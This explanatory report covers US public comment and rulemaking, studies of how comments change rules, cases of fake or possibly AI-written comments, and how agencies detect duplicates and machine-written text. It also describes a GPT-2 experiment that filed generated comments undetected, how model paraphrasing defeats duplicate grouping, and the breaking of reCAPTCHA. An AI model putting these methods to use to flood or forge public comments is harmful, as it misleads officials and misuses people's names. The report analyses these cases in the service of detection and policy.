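# AI in Legislative Drafting and Public Comment on Regulations

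## How do public comment and law drafting work?

Governments make law mainly through statutes, which legislatures pass, and regulations, which agencies then write to fill in the details. Regulations are as binding as statutes. In many countries the public can respond in writing to a proposed regulation before it takes effect. Citizens and lobbyists now use language models (AI systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini that produce and analyse text) to write these comments, officials use them to draft legal text, and agencies use them to sort and summarise the comments they receive. The effects of these systems, good or bad, depend on how the procedures work without them.

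### One regulation from start to finish

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 makes notice-and-comment rulemaking the default procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the steps. An agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, then accepts written comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through the website Regulations.gov. The agency reviews the comments, may change the proposal, and publishes a final rule with its reasons and its responses to the comments. For rules of any significance, a White House office reviews the text before the proposal is published and again before the final rule is. The proposal, the comments and the final rule together make up the docket.

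A recent rule on what small shops must stock illustrates the procedure. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households buy food at authorised stores, which must stock a minimum range of staple foods. In 2014 Congress raised the minimum from three varieties to seven in each of four categories, including dairy. The Department of Agriculture wrote a rule in 2016 to carry this out. *When Models Disagree* (2026) later used comments on that rule to test language models. Congress then barred the department from enforcing the new minimum until it defined "variety" more broadly. The department's first attempt at a definition, in 2019, drew almost 9,000 comments, the overwhelming majority of them opposed. The department cited that opposition as one reason for starting again with the Food and Nutrition Service's *Updated Staple Food Stocking Standards for Retailers* (2025).

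The new proposal was published on 25 September 2025 and drew 231 comments during its two-month comment period. According to the final rule, *Updated Staple Food Stocking Standards* (Federal Register, 2026), 65 of these were form letters from two campaigns. Of the rest, the department classed 112 as substantive, another 50 as unique, three as off topic and one as a duplicate.

About 100 commenters wanted more flexibility on dairy, and many of them warned that small shops could not meet the requirement. The department agreed to count shredded cheese and sour cream as separate varieties, and flavoured milk separately from plain. It refused to separate full-fat from reduced-fat products, because a shop could then fill its dairy quota with little besides milk and cheese. It wrote that commenters had convinced it to separate whole-grain bread and pasta from the ordinary kinds. Two commenters asked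 it to stop counting butter as a staple, and it agreed. A trade association asked why the proposal treated whole-muscle meat jerky differently from other jerky. The department found no meaningful difference and removed all jerky from the list of staples. Several people wanted limits on sugar and salt, but the department replied that this was outside the rulemaking. Comments could not change the number seven, because Congress had set it.

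### The duty to consider and answer

The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) requires an agency making a rule to let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments", consider the relevant material, and publish "a concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. It does not require the agency to reply to comments. Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that the courts added that duty. From the 1960s and 1970s on, judges held that an agency that leaves a weighty objection unanswered has not reasoned properly, and that a court may strike down its rule as arbitrary. In 2015 the Supreme Court restated the duty as a procedural requirement that agencies consider and respond to significant comments.

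Whether an agency must answer a comment then depends on whether the comment is "significant". Under a common test, a comment is significant if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies need not answer points that are obscure, purely speculative or buried deep in a long filing. The boundary is unclear. Levin describes two appeals courts that considered the same comment, from a land conservancy, on the same tax regulation. One held that the Treasury had answered it too cursorily, and the other held that the comment had needed no answer.

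Even a single comment can have large consequences. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to curb air pollution that drifts across state lines. The majority thought the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to an objection about what would happen if the plan covered fewer states. The four dissenting justices replied that only one of the many comments had raised the objection, and that it had done so ambiguously. Levin counts such cases among the drawbacks of the duty to answer comments, along with slower rulemaking and the chance it gives well-funded groups to overwhelm an agency with filings. He still thinks the duty is worth having because it makes officials look at alternatives and gives the people who lose an explanation.

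Agencies can sometimes skip the comment period, chiefly when they find "good cause", such as an emergency. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that agencies had cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed. These rules take effect first, and agencies typically invite comments afterwards. Some lawyers think the current administration has stretched the exceptions too far. One law professor said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* that the administration was trying to remake the procedure "by fiat".

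### Why comments are not votes, and why numbers still matter

According to a tip sheet for commenters on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, "one well supported comment is often more influential than a thousand form letters". This is because the laws behind most regulations tell an agency to decide on evidence and statutory criteria, and generally don't let it decide by counting comments. A count would also mean little because commenters are not a representative sample of any group, as Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* points out. The butter decision fits this explanation, since two comments were enough to persuade the agency. So does EPA's repeal of its "endangerment finding", the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, on which federal limits for vehicle emissions rested. EPA received over 570,000 comments on the proposed repeal and went ahead in February 2026,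 according to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*. It did drop a science-based argument that it had proposed as an alternative ground, as Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) note in *Eliminating the Foundation*. Objections in the docket may have contributed to this, but the change alone does not prove it.

Some people think the number of comments should carry some weight. The law professor Nina Mendelson has argued that agencies should take the scattered comments of ordinary people seriously as expressions of democratic preference. An individual's comment also usually contains more than a yes or a no. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform gives the example of someone with a prosthetic leg who comments on a disability regulation. Who that person is surely affects what the agency can learn from the comment.

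In practice, the volume of comments has influence that the law does not give it. Marcum and Paine (2026), two former federal officials who had to read and answer comments, observe in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that dockets rarely receive 100,000 comments or more, but those that do can get a lot of press. Reporters can also get the count wrong. In 2026 they reported 500,000 comments on a White House proposal about federal grants, when the true number was a little over 164,000. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* how such a figure could arise. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the public total. When they tried this on one docket, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The agency that runs the site stopped asking for this number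 in September 2026.

Officials do sometimes respond to an organised public. Krebs (2026), in *Public Comment Periods Don't Usually Matter Much to the Feds*, reports that an unusually short comment period on wetland drainage rallied duck hunters and made the US Fish and Wildlife Service hesitate. Large numbers of comments also take up an agency's time, whatever they contain. Revesz, who ran the White House regulatory office until January 2025, described an agency that used software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones, which is still a lot to read.

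### Consultations elsewhere, and bills

Many other developed countries concentrate on engaging particular stakeholders, according to a panel in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*. They also hold open consultations. In Britain, a department typically publishes a paper with a list of questions, takes answers for some weeks and later issues a government response. Britain has no general statute like the American one for this process. Its courts expect a department that consults to do so before it has made up its mind, and to consider the answers conscientiously, but the obligation to answer particular points is weaker than in the United States.

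With bills, by contrast, a legislator or minister decides what a law should achieve and instructs professional drafters, such as the lawyers in the US Congress's legislative counsel offices. The drafters turn those instructions into clauses and fit them to existing law. Lobbyists and advocacy groups also supply finished text, which a legislator may introduce with few changes. Committees may hear witnesses, but a legislature does not have to reply to the public in writing, and no docket records who supplied each sentence.

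### How much comments change

For regulations, the docket makes it possible to trace the influence of comments, at least roughly. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on the rules of 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026. Of these, 30.6 million went to the telecommunications regulator, most of them in one fight over internet regulation, so the researchers grouped near-identical comments and took a representative from each group. They used language models to split proposals and final rules into separate provisions, split comments into separate claims, and match the claims to the provisions.

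Where an agency had rewritten a provision, the final text adopted wording from 10.8% of the comments on it, and the agency engaged with the substance of a further 11.8% in its own words. For provisions the agency had added, the figures were 26% and 32%. Human reviewers who checked a sample blind confirmed 80% of the cases that the model had labelled as direct borrowing.

These percentages cover a small part of the record. By the paper's counts, agencies kept about half of all proposed provisions as they were, dropped 43% and rewrote only 8%. The 10.8% refers to comments on the rewritten provisions. The 26% refers to comments that the software had already linked to a new provision, so some similarity in wording is to be expected. Still, the overlap is hard to attribute to chance, because agencies used the wording of 74% of the comments they said they agreed with and only 2.6% of those they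 rejected. Of the comments they answered, they agreed with 25%, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%.

About 30% of comments had technical content, such as citations of statutes or objections to a specific provision, which contradicts the idea that dockets hold mostly noise. Industry wrote mainly about costs (63% of its claims) and law firms about legal authority (67%), while labour unions raised safety more than anything else. Individuals' claims were spread most widely across topics, which makes them harder for an agency to engage with systematically.

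In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) examined 12,243 separate obligations that EPA proposed in 29 rulemakings between 2010 and 2022 to see which ones drew comments and which ones changed. Commenters addressed only 5.6% of them. EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5% of the rest. Within any one rulemaking, though, the link was too weak to establish. The odds ratio was 1.54, where 1 would mean no association, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 2.87. Rules that attract many comments may simply change more overall.

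Support and opposition made no clear difference either. EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that could be due to chance. Some obligations had both, which makes the comparison less clear, but the result is not what we would expect if EPA were counting votes. Fan and Yao also found that comments from organisations were concentrated on obligations where EPA only polished the wording. That result is less certain because they had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it, and a stricter rule for guessing left almost no organisations to compare.

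The two studies are compatible. An agency can borrow a commenter's sentence in one clause and rewrite many others because of White House review, a lawsuit or a change of mind. Most of the revisions that Fan and Yao counted were to obligations no commenter had addressed. They conclude that inequality enters early in the process. Everyone has the same right to comment, but it takes time and skill to find the one obligation in a 200-page proposal that will hurt you and to propose a replacement.

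### Where a language model can stand

A model that writes for the commenter could supply some of that skill. It could help a shopkeeper who knows that yogurt spoils before it sells but does not know which subparagraph governs yogurt. It would also affect people who did not choose to use it: the officials who must read the comments, the other commenters who compete for their attention and, in the worst case, people whose names appear on comments they never saw. The Brookings essay, written in ChatGPT's first months, warned that a campaign could use such a tool to phrase one message in thousands of ways, which would defeat the software that agencies use to group duplicates. Spangher and colleagues used the same data to build DOCKETBench, which tests whether the tools can identify what a shopkeeper or a union would want to say.

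The second position is drafting for the lawmaker, where the model helps a legislator or official who has to produce a text, or a lobbyist who hopes to supply one. The law affects everyone it binds, and none of them can opt out. The SNAP rule, for example, applies to about 269,000 stores, and small choices of wording determine what they must stock. Under its definition, bread with any amount of whole grain counts as whole-grain bread.

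A model can also save agency staff time by sorting comments by subject, summarising them and drafting replies. This affects every commenter, including those who wrote every word themselves, because the law requires the agency to consider their comments and they have no say in what reads them first. In the SNAP docket, about 100 commenters raised dairy and two raised butter. A summary of the most common themes would have included dairy but might well have left out butter, and an official who relied on it would then have missed an argument that changed the rule.

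## Have AI-written comments changed decisions?

Language models have written some of the comments that reach American regulators, and some people have found their names on comments they never sent. Nobody has yet shown that machine-written comments changed an official decision. News reports often suggest otherwise because they conflate whether a machine wrote the comment, whether the person named on it agreed to send it, and whether it influenced officials. For example, a comment filed under a stolen name may be a form letter written without AI, and people may use a model to express their own views.

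### The net neutrality docket of 2017

The largest known case of fake public comments came before modern language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

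Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, spent $4.2 million on 8.5 million of the fake comments, almost half the total, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The money went to "lead generators", firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. They were supposed to recruit real supporters with rewards such as gift cards. Instead they copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that these people had joined the campaign. One firm used details stolen in a data breach and posted online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs.

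Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three more paid $615,000 two years later, which Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) described as trivial. Fake comments appeared on both sides of the dispute, as Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC* notes, and one college student produced millions of comments.

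One campaign generated 1.3 million comments without AI by assembling sentences from interchangeable phrases, so that one comment began "I strongly" and the next "I want to". Weiss calculates in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that a sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. Analysts discovered the method when they lined up the comments and saw the same phrases recurring in the same order.

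The fake comments probably did not change the outcome. The FCC had proposed the repeal before any comments came in, and it voted 3–2 for repeal that December. The campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", according to the attorney general's findings in Fierce Network's *NY AG accuses broadband companies of fueling fake net neutrality comments*, which suggests it already expected him to favor repeal. Weiss cites estimates that more than 99% of the comments likely to be genuine opposed the repeal. The FCC could have overridden that opposition without the fake comments, because the law does not require it to count comments for and against.

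### A test with generated comments

Weiss wanted to know whether a language model could do the same without leaving such a pattern. In October 2019 the federal government was taking comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released that year, and trained it further on comments people had submitted earlier. A program then filed the model's output through the official website, and nothing on the site stopped it.

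In four days the program filed 1,001 comments. Weiss stopped it once they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments submitted. Many were relevant, discussing how many people would lose coverage, what the change would cost the government and how much paperwork it would create. Some described invented personal experiences. Weiss then formally withdrew them all. In a follow-up survey, 108 online workers practised on easier examples and then tried to tell the generated comments from the others. They classified the generated ones correctly 49.63% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

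The experiment showed that one person with free software could submit most of the comments in a small docket. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, so writing quality is no longer an obstacle. The experiment did not show whether the comments would have misled Medicaid officials. The survey's participants were not officials, who might have noticed claims that did not fit the programme, and the comments were withdrawn before they could affect a decision.

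### The South Coast air district

People most often cite a case from Southern California as proof that AI comments can defeat a regulation. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. Emission-free models were to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales from 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid $100 for each gas furnace they sold within the remaining share and $500 for each one beyond it. Fees for water heaters would have been lower. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

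Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an agenda item usually draws fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation that appears in Government Technology, later used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, and he did not answer the newspaper's question about who had paid.

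The headline makes a stronger claim than the story, which says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick had billed itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and much of the later coverage relies on that slogan. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI tools in this campaign, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI to personalise messages. *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), from the magazine Fast Company, explains that the platform asks a supporter a few questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and writes an email from the answers. A campaigner for the Sierra Club, an environmental group that backed the rules, told Takemura that the denial was hard to believe. Planning Magazine's *Your Online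 Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined the emails' wording and metadata and found them suspect, but did not conclude that AI had written them. AI may therefore have written the emails, but no one has produced direct evidence that it did.

The evidence that the campaign used names without consent is better, but there is very little of it. The district contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, or "roughly 175" in some accounts. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a message and three had no knowledge of it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of falsely attributed emails could lie anywhere between about 15% and 95%. They were not a random sample, because 97% never answered, and someone shocked to learn of a forged email may be more likely to reply than someone who sent one and forgot about it. The Sierra Club's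 campaigner separately reached four more people on the list, who all said they had sent nothing, but the campaigner was looking for that answer. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent.

Other oddities have more than one possible explanation. Several emails under different names came from the same CiviClick address, which could mean that they were forged or that the service was forwarding mail for real users. Another email thanked the district's executive director for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. It looks like a template sent to everyone on a list, and the person named at the bottom may or may not have agreed to it.

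Both sides think the campaign affected the outcome. Klink said in a sponsored article in a trade magazine that the platform "made the ultimate difference", and people inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But both have reasons to say so. Klink and CiviClick sell such campaigns and gain from a reputation for winning. The agency's staff had just lost a rule they had worked on for two years, and it is easier to blame suspicious emails than to accept that the board disagreed with them.

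The board had other reasons to vote no. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that members cited the cost to property owners and manufacturers and the strain on the electric grid. The gas utility and its allies had persuaded officials in dozens of cities to oppose the rules. Several board members are themselves mayors, council members or county supervisors, and may have listened to those officials more than to email. On the day of the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board adopted the rules. More than 200 people spoke at the meeting, for and against.

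The rules received only five votes, so at least two members would have had to switch for them to pass. The emails could have moved two members, but there is no public evidence about whether they moved any particular member. After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7–4 to look at milder options. That vote is consistent with members thinking the proposal went too far, whether or not the emails had helped persuade them. Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote.

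### Stolen names elsewhere

In North Carolina, CiviClick also sent emails in support of a gas pipeline. When two county commissioners replied to constituents who had apparently emailed them, the constituents didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

The air district for the San Francisco Bay Area received emails opposing its rules through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. A watchdog group obtained 85 of them under the state's public records law. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of the 85 (about 12%) had been sent in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club (2026). "This was forged. I never wrote the letter," one of those people said. This evidence is firmer than the South Coast district's because the confirmed cases come from a known set of emails. However, it only shows a lack of consent. As Takemura points out, AI may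 or may not have written the text.

Reports from Ohio raise the same problem over energy projects. The state's regulators have received comments in the names of people who did not authorise them or do not exist, and have done little about it, according to a news report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists in *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). The report is about false identities, and calls the feedback only "seemingly fake". Bloomberg went further in a passage quoted in Goddard's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), describing the comments on energy projects and green regulations as "often generated with the help of automation tools and artificial intelligence". Automation includes the mail-merge software that campaigns have used for decades, so Bloomberg's description could be true even if AI wrote very few of the comments.

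### Washington State's income tax

In February 2026 Washington State's legislature was considering a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. The legislature lets anyone register online as "pro" or "con" before a hearing, and it publishes the totals. By the time of a House committee hearing, a state record of more than 100,000 people had apparently registered against the tax.

State senator Victoria Hunt, who had co-sponsored the bill, found that someone had signed her in as an opponent. So did a former congressman and the leaders of two unions that supported the tax. One of the union leaders was registered at 4:32 in the morning. Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigned for the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 such cases. It also counted 37,824 duplicate names across two hearings, but acknowledged that some might be different people with common names. GeekWire reported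 that the form had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. But nothing appears to have checked that the name and address belonged to the person filling it in, according to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026).

A duplicate name is not evidence that a language model wrote anything. A sign-in consists of a name, some contact details and a choice between "pro" and "con", with written testimony optional, so a simple script or a person can fill in the form. Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (2026) nevertheless called the duplicates fake AI comments. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, wrote that the campaign appeared to be the first "driven by an artificial intelligence-backed system".

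The fraud does not explain the size of the opposition either. *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a blog post, applied the same tests to both sides in all 123,289 sign-in records for the House hearing. After removing names that appeared only at night, it counted about 90,000 distinct opponents and 9,100 supporters. Nobody verified those names, so the count cannot establish how many were real. The post also cites possible fraud among the supporters, because hundreds of their names appeared during one night and never in the daytime, but this evidence is weak, since anyone who signed in only once, at night, would fit the same pattern. Subtracting every duplicate that Invest in Washington Now found for the House hearing would still leave more than 75,000 sign-ins against the tax, which also suggests that opponents far outnumbered supporters.

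A lopsided count of sign-ins doesn't measure public opinion as a poll does, and supporters cited polls in which over 60% of the public favoured the tax. But many of the opponents were real, and the talk of bots offended them. Followers of the Senate Republicans began posting "I'm not a bot. I signed in CON", according to the Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill*. False sign-ins also hurt real opponents by giving supporters a reason to dismiss their views.

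The sign-ins, both genuine and false, did not stop the bill. The House passed it 51–46 on 10 March and the governor signed it on 30 March, according to Lynnwood Times' *Ferguson signs new income tax bill, lawsuit and referendum challenges begin* (2026).

### Comments that AI certainly helped to write

The clearest evidence of machine-written comments comes from a case with no known forgery. In August 2023 the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed rules on reporting sales of digital assets, such as cryptocurrency. The docket holds 44,821 comments. Some commenters said openly that they had used AI, as GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) confirmed from the docket. Others complained that machine-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would drown out their concerns.

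IRS officials told the GAO that AI-written comments take more work to handle than copies of an interest group's template. Staff can group the copies and answer them together. AI writes a different comment for each person, even when they all make the same point, so staff have to read every comment to find the overlap. For comparison, the officials had a second docket, on clean hydrogen tax credits, which received 29,989 comments after interest groups supplied templates.

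Neither flood of comments substantially changed the timetable for the rules. The officials said they had enough staff at the time, and they issued the digital asset rules in July and December 2024. Congress then overturned the rule on digital asset transactions, and the president signed the resolution in April 2025. Congress makes such decisions on its own and the industry had other ways to reach it, so the repeal is not evidence that the AI comments had an effect. The GAO did not trace whether any of the AI-assisted comments led the Treasury to change a clause, though one may have. If so, the person who sent it used the procedure as the law intends.

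### How unusual a flood is

Dockets with tens of thousands of comments are unusual. The GAO picked ten proposed tax regulations at random and found that half had drawn 11 comments or fewer, including one that had drawn none. One regulation, on religious exemptions from health coverage rules, had drawn 11,050, about 40 times as many as the other nine combined.

The same pattern holds across the government. Marcum and Paine counted 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov. The average is about 317 per docket, but almost no docket is close to it, because a few enormous ones pull it up. These figures exclude the FCC, which runs its own comment system. Its net neutrality docket alone received more comments than Regulations.gov has published for all the other agencies' rules combined.

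Large dockets are becoming more common. The site's agencies published an average of about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025, without opening proportionally more dockets. AI does not explain the first sixfold increase, which ended before language models could write a usable comment and came partly from agencies moving to the website. The figures cover only the comments agencies publish, and agencies differ in how they post duplicates.

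The 2026 dispute over federal grants shows that a reported comment count can be far from the real total. The White House budget office had proposed to give political appointees more power over which research the government funds. The website's comment counter stood at about 98,900 on 9 July, according to Eos, and at 496,769 when the comment period closed four days later, according to McKenzie (2026). *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) attributed the high count to a box, since removed, in which commenters could state how many people they represented. But it put the true figure close to the roughly 50,000 comments already online, about a third of the real total.

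Inflating that counter did not require AI. The comments almost certainly leaned against the proposal, since Tech Policy Press found that 94% of the roughly 51,000 it analysed were opposed. Form letters made up only 16% of the total, from which it concluded that the opposition was mostly grassroots. That inference is less safe than it was a few years ago, because the IRS officials' experience suggests that comments with different wording may now come from one campaign whose supporters all used a model. Scientific societies had set up tools to help people comment on the grants rule. Such help is legitimate, but the share of form letters no longer measures how much of a response is organised.

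### What would show that a flood changed a decision

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, an article by legal scholars that predates ChatGPT, concluded that such comments cause agencies real difficulties but do not generally undermine the rulemaking procedure. That probably still holds for federal rules, because agencies must justify them with arguments rather than comment counts. That requirement does not protect an elected board that receives 20,000 emails the week before a close vote.

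An investigator trying to show that a flood of AI-written comments changed a decision would have to establish what the officials would have done without it. Good evidence would be a draft or private vote count from before the flood, a change of position soon after it, and messages from the time in which officials give the number of comments as their reason. It would also help to compare the votes of board members who received the comments with those of members who did not, or the board's votes with those of a similar board that faced the same lobbying without a flood.

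To attribute the change to fake opinion, the investigator would also need to check whether the people named as senders had consented. This is not especially difficult. Even for 20,000 emails, the investigator could estimate the share of false ones to within seven percentage points from about 200 answers to a random sample, provided that they kept calling and writing until nearly everyone in the sample had answered. To attribute the change to AI, the investigator would need platform records showing that a model composed the text, and some reason to think that ordinary form letters would have failed. The net neutrality campaign reached 8.5 million comments without a language model. AI makes little difference if officials respond only to the number of emails, but it matters more if they would have recognised identical letters as a campaign and discounted them.

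Agencies sometimes say that opposition influenced their decisions, as the Department of Agriculture did when it abandoned its 2019 definition of "variety". If most of the comments on that definition had turned out to be forged, that would have been strong evidence that fake comments helped change a decision.

None of the known cases shows that AI-written comments changed a decision. South Coast comes closest, because the board rejected its staff's proposal and people on both sides credit the emails. To settle the question, someone would have to obtain CiviClick's records of who agreed to what and ask the seven members who voted no, preferably under oath, why they did so.

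## Can agencies detect fake and machine-written comments?

Software can find copies of a form letter fairly reliably, but it is less reliable at telling whether a model wrote a comment. No analysis of the wording can show whether the person named on a comment agreed to send it. In the White House regulatory office's statement of November 2024, Revesz treated mass, machine-written and falsely attributed comments as separate problems. Mass campaigns mainly take up staff time. Machine-written text can add to that work, but it can also help someone new to the process take part. False attribution harms the person whose name is used and misleads officials about who holds a view, even if a human wrote the comment.

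### How software finds copies

Most software for this job compares wording. A common method breaks each comment into overlapping sequences of a few words, say three. "Small shops cannot sell seven kinds of dairy" contains six of them, including "small shops cannot" and "shops cannot sell". The program then counts the sequences that two comments share and divides by the number of distinct sequences across both. The result runs from 0, when the comments share no sequences, to 1, when their sets of sequences are identical.

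| Compared with "Small shops cannot sell seven kinds of dairy" | Shared sequences | Different sequences in total | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rural shops cannot sell seven kinds of dairy" | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| "Small shops can sell seven kinds of dairy" | 3 | 9 | 33% |
| "A corner store has no way to carry seven different dairy products" | 0 | 16 | 0% |

Next, the program links every pair of comments whose overlap passes a threshold, such as 70%, and treats linked comments as one group. Staff can read one letter from each group and then whatever individual senders added.

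Comparing every pair of comments would take too long in a large docket, since 300,000 comments form about 45 billion pairs. A technique called MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. It uses a formula to turn each word sequence in a comment into a number and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two comments have the same smallest number equals their overlap. If the program repeats this with 100 formulas, the share of matches is a good estimate of the overlap. The program then only has to examine pairs that match several times.

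Agencies have used similar software for years. Shulman, a political scientist who sells such software, writes that it spares agencies the expense of sorting modified form letters by hand. Revesz did not explain how the government's own tool had reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000.

Even with ordinary form letters, the method can group comments that contradict each other. Changing one word in the middle of a 300-word letter leaves an overlap of about 98%, so if someone changes "support" to "oppose", the program will still group the letter with the ones it contradicts. Staff therefore need to see how each letter differs from the rest of its group.

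The public may be unable to check the grouping, because EPA posts one representative letter for each mass campaign. According to Marcum and Haddad, EPA received 121,798 comments on its recent proposal on which waters federal law protects and posted 2,095, of which 47 stood for whole campaigns. Outsiders cannot compare the unposted letters or ask the senders about them. They may also confuse this practice with an inflated count. The record for a maintenance order on a single Airbus model showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. The only explanation Marcum and Haddad could think of was that someone had typed a large number into the comment form.

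### When a model rewords every copy

The corner-store sentence in the table makes the same complaint as the original but has no overlap with it. A campaign that asks a model to write a new letter for each supporter can produce thousands of such variations, and the program would put each in its own group. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the sentence with the opposite meaning scores higher than the paraphrase. IRS staff ran into this problem with the comments on digital assets.

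Software can also compare comments by meaning. A language model turns each comment into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can then group the comments with similar lists. This would probably put the corner-store sentence with the original, so staff could answer the complaint once.

But similar meaning is not evidence of a campaign. Two shopkeepers who have never met may both complain about dairy because both have small fridges. To show that someone organised the comments, an agency needs evidence from outside the text, such as when they arrived and which service delivered them. Even that may be inconclusive, as it was for the South Coast air district.

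### How well AI-text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. Others are trained on large collections of text labelled as human- or machine-written. Early detectors performed badly. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text in its tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, and many comments from individuals are shorter than that. The company withdrew the tool six months after releasing it.

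Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English exam for foreign students. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their words easier to predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%.

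The best detectors have improved since the 2023 results that people often cite to claim detection is hopeless. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on AI text that had gone through tools meant to disguise it. But the study used material such as news articles and reviews, and the models people use have changed since 2025. An agency would still need to test a detector on the kind of comments it receives, including some by non-native writers.

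Small error rates also matter in a large docket. Suppose that a model wrote 1,000 of 10,000 comments. A detector with the error rates of OpenAI's old tool would flag 260 of the machine-written comments and 810 of the others, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. A detector that caught 95% of the machine-written comments and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others would produce 950 correct flags and 45 wrong ones. An agency could reasonably use that second detector to estimate how common AI writing was in the docket, but if it discarded the flagged comments, it would ignore 45 people who had written their own.

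Correctly flagging a comment as machine-written also gives an agency little evidence of whether it is genuine. A nurse might dictate three objections to a hospital rule and ask a model to turn them into a letter. The model produced the wording, but the objections and the decision to send them are the nurse's. Someone else might ask a model for an argument and rewrite it in their own words, which a detector would probably miss. Neither comment is fake. If a campaign worker writes a letter without AI and files it under a stranger's name, that comment is fake, but even a perfect AI detector would not flag it.

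### Checking who sent a comment

The cheapest check is a CAPTCHA. Regulations.gov uses reCAPTCHA v2, which may ask visitors to pick out pictures of traffic lights, for example. This slows down crude scripts, but Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) showed in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that image-recognition software could solve all of its picture puzzles. Such tests can also shut out people with disabilities. At best, they show that a human filled in the form, but that person could have typed anyone's name. False names got onto Washington State's sign-in list despite its CAPTCHA.

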